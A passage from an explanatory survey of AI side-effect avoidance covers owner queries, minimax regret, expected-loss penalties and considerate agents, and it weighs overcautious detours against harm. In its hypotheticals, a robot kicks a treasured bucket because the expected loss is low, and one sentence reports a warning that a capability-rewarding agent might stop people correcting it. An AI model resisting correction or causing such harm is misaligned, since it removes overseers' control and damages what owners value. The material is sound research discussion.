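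In this scheme, the robot at first avoids both the dust and the vase. If it asks about both, the owner says it may disturb the dust but not the vase, and the robot takes the short way through the dust. The answer would be just as clear for the two buckets of water, because the bereaved owner can say which one matters, even though no sensor could tell them apart.

Asking about every feature could take too many questions, so Zhang and colleagues have the robot ask only about features that could affect its route. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest path crosses a carpet, two slower ones involve moving a box and opening a door, and a fourth goes around the boxes but still uses the door. The building also has a third box and another door, but the robot never asks about them because no answer would make touching them worthwhile.

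If the robot may ask its owner only one question, about at most k features, it has to choose which features to ask about. Zhang and colleagues use *minimax regret*. For each possible question, the robot calculates how much it could lose, given the least favorable answers, by asking that question instead of the best alternative. It then asks the question with the smallest such loss. In 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, the method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search in much less time. It also did better than a faster rule of thumb when there were many relevant features to choose from.

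A detailed description of the world also makes this harder. If the dust is one feature, the owner answers one question about it, however many ways it can be arranged, but ten specks described separately could require ten questions. If a house contains sixty worthless objects and avoiding each loses 1 unit of reward, a robot that may ask about only four can recover at most 4 of the 60 units. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the answer is guaranteed to be the same for every box, the robot needs to ask about only one. An owner could probably give that guarantee for specks of dust, but not for a row of buckets if one might hold the bathwater.

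If the robot has no safe route without permission, it must keep asking until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) presents an algorithm that tries to do this while asking about as few side effects as possible. In the room where dust lies across the only path, one question about the dust might be enough.

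A robot can also learn which side effects matter after it has caused them. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent that pushes a box over a rug and dirties it because its model of the task doesn't include rugs. In one of the paper's two approaches, the agent learns from the user's feedback, and in the other, the user changes the surroundings. Feedback comes too late to save the first priceless vase a robot breaks, but it could stop the robot from continuing to make detours around dust.

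Lindner and colleagues suggest combining questions with an impact penalty. A high penalty would prompt the agent to ask the designer for feedback, and would not have to count against the action directly. Relative reachability would still assign a high penalty to sweeping up dust, but the owner would lose only the time needed to answer. The 2026 rule of asking before any irreversible tool call is similar, though it applies to every such call and not only to those whose impact appears large.

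### Goals that people are likely to have

Another repair is to penalize only the lost ability to do things that people may want done. A change then counts as harmless if it interferes with none of them. Krakovna and colleagues suggested that their method for preserving future tasks could learn from human feedback which tasks are likely, instead of treating every state as an equally likely goal.

By itself, this would have the same problem as weights, because each of their future tasks is to reach one complete state. A request for flowers in the vase would have to specify where the dust should be, and any arrangement the robot could no longer reach would count as a lost task. Each task has to be a set of states, such as "flowers in the vase, dust anywhere". Then, if the next task has a 30 percent chance of needing the vase, and no task needs the dust, the expected loss is 0.3 for breaking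 the vase and 0 for sweeping the dust.

*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies this idea to robots that carry out one task after another in the same place. When planning the current task, the robot also counts the expected effort of the tasks that may come next. In one example, it has to put a block in a red region that another block is obstructing. A planner that considers only the current task moves the obstacle to a blue region, which the next task will need, and has to move it again later. The anticipatory planner moves the obstacle to a white region instead, which takes slightly more effort at first. Neither planner penalizes changes to a part of the table that no task uses.

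#### Expected loss under uncertain goals

The same idea has an exact form in Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. They imagine an agent that doesn't yet know its real goal. It has only a probability distribution over possible goals, and at each step there is a fixed probability p that a person tells it which one is right. From then on, it pursues that goal as well as it can. They prove that before it finds out, the agent does best by maximizing

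R̄(s) − (p / (1 − p)) · E[V(baseline) − V(s)]

R̄(s) is the average reward of state s over the possible goals, and V is the most the agent could still achieve for a goal from a given state. The expectation is over the possible goals, and the baseline is the state that some default behavior, such as doing nothing, would have led to. The result looks like an impact penalty with p/(1 − p) in place of β. If the person has an even chance of revealing the goal at each step, this weight is 1.

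This formula precisely defines a harmless change as one that causes no expected loss. If none of the possible goals depends on the dust, disturbing it has no penalty, however detailed the description of the room. But the definition depends entirely on the distribution. If the distribution assigns an independent random reward to every state, the expected losses for the dust and the vase are equal, as with random auxiliary goals.

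A change with zero expected loss can also still harm someone, because gains and losses can cancel. Suppose a vase's owner is equally likely to want it green or blue. Permanently dyeing a green vase blue then has zero expected loss, but an even chance of ruining something the owner wanted. The formula also rewards an agent for becoming more capable. Turner and colleagues warn that this may be unwise around people, since the agent might prevent them from correcting it. Their model excludes this possibility by assuming that the agent's actions cannot affect when it learns the real goal.

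#### What other people can still do

All these versions measure what the robot can still do. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, measure instead how well others can do after the robot has finished. They give the robot a set of *value functions*, each of which states how good any situation is for some person or other agent, and a probability for each. One version adds to the robot's final reward

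α · Σ P(V) · min(V(end), V(start))

where α sets how much the robot cares about others. Because of the minimum, the robot loses reward if it leaves someone worse off than at the start, but gains nothing for leaving them better off. A loss for one possible owner therefore no longer cancels with a gain for another, and dyeing the vase counts as harmful.

Because this version uses the owner's value function, it also removes AUP's penalty for gluing down a rug that the robot can't cross but its owner can. But one person's gains and losses can still cancel out. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that the robot might cause a harmful side effect and then do just enough good to make up for it.

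They also offer a cautious version, which considers only the value function that comes out worst, however unlikely it is. This could help prevent rare disasters, but it could also bring back the penalty for moving dust. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that moving the dust would make someone lose 10 units, the expected loss is only 0.01, but in the cautious version the full loss of 10 could determine what the robot does.

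Even an accurate distribution of goals doesn't protect everyone. In the earlier example, the robot lost 2 units of reward by walking around a bucket and did 10 units of harm by kicking a treasured one. If one bucket in a hundred is treasured, the expected loss from kicking a bucket is only 0.1, so the robot kicks them all, including the one with the bathwater. To do better, it would need evidence about that bucket's owner, which it could get by asking a question or observing the state of the room.

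### Is partial information about values enough?

Krakovna and Armstrong both thought that an impact measure would need some information about human preferences but not all of it. The room gives a rough idea of how much less might be enough. With a vase and ten separate specks of dust, it has 20,480 states, and a complete account of the owner's values could require a number for each one. To decide what to protect, the robot needs only eleven yes-or-no answers, one for each object, or two if it treats the specks as a group. The owner doesn't have to say how much the vase is worth, or even whether a broken vase is better or worse than an intact one.

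This comparison favors the partial approach because it assumes that somebody has already divided the room into the right features and that each can be judged separately. Neither assumption holds for the vase that the owner chose to match a set of plates. Yes-or-no answers also give the robot no way to choose between two protected objects when it cannot save both. Lindner and colleagues doubt that the problem becomes much easier in general. A designer can use the goals in the penalty to assign different values to different side effects, but those goals have to be adequate in every state the agent might reach. The designer can make the same mistakes in writing them as in writing the original reward function, and Lindner and colleagues consider how to specify such values an unsolved problem.

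Krakovna said on AXRP that she was not very certain that including preferences in an impact measure would be easier than learning values in general. She saw a possible advantage in having one part of the reward function cover the task and another cover low impact, because people may then find it easier to understand what the system has learned. A designer could notice, for example, that the low-impact part gives a large weight to dust.

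Turner rejected Armstrong's framing of the problem. He agreed that it is very hard to look at the world and infer what it would mean for people to be minimally affected, and concluded that designers shouldn't try. He preferred to penalize the agent for gaining power. That avoids the question, but it leaves buckets and vases unprotected.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed using a general penalty as the starting point for learning from human feedback. They doubted that an agent could reliably learn to avoid side effects from feedback alone, since this would depend on how varied the feedback was and how well the agent generalized from it. With the penalty in place, a new robot would avoid the vase, the dust and everything else it could not restore, and its owner would correct it when this caution became a nuisance. Most owners would soon tell it to stop walking around the dust, but they would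 not need to teach it to avoid the vase.
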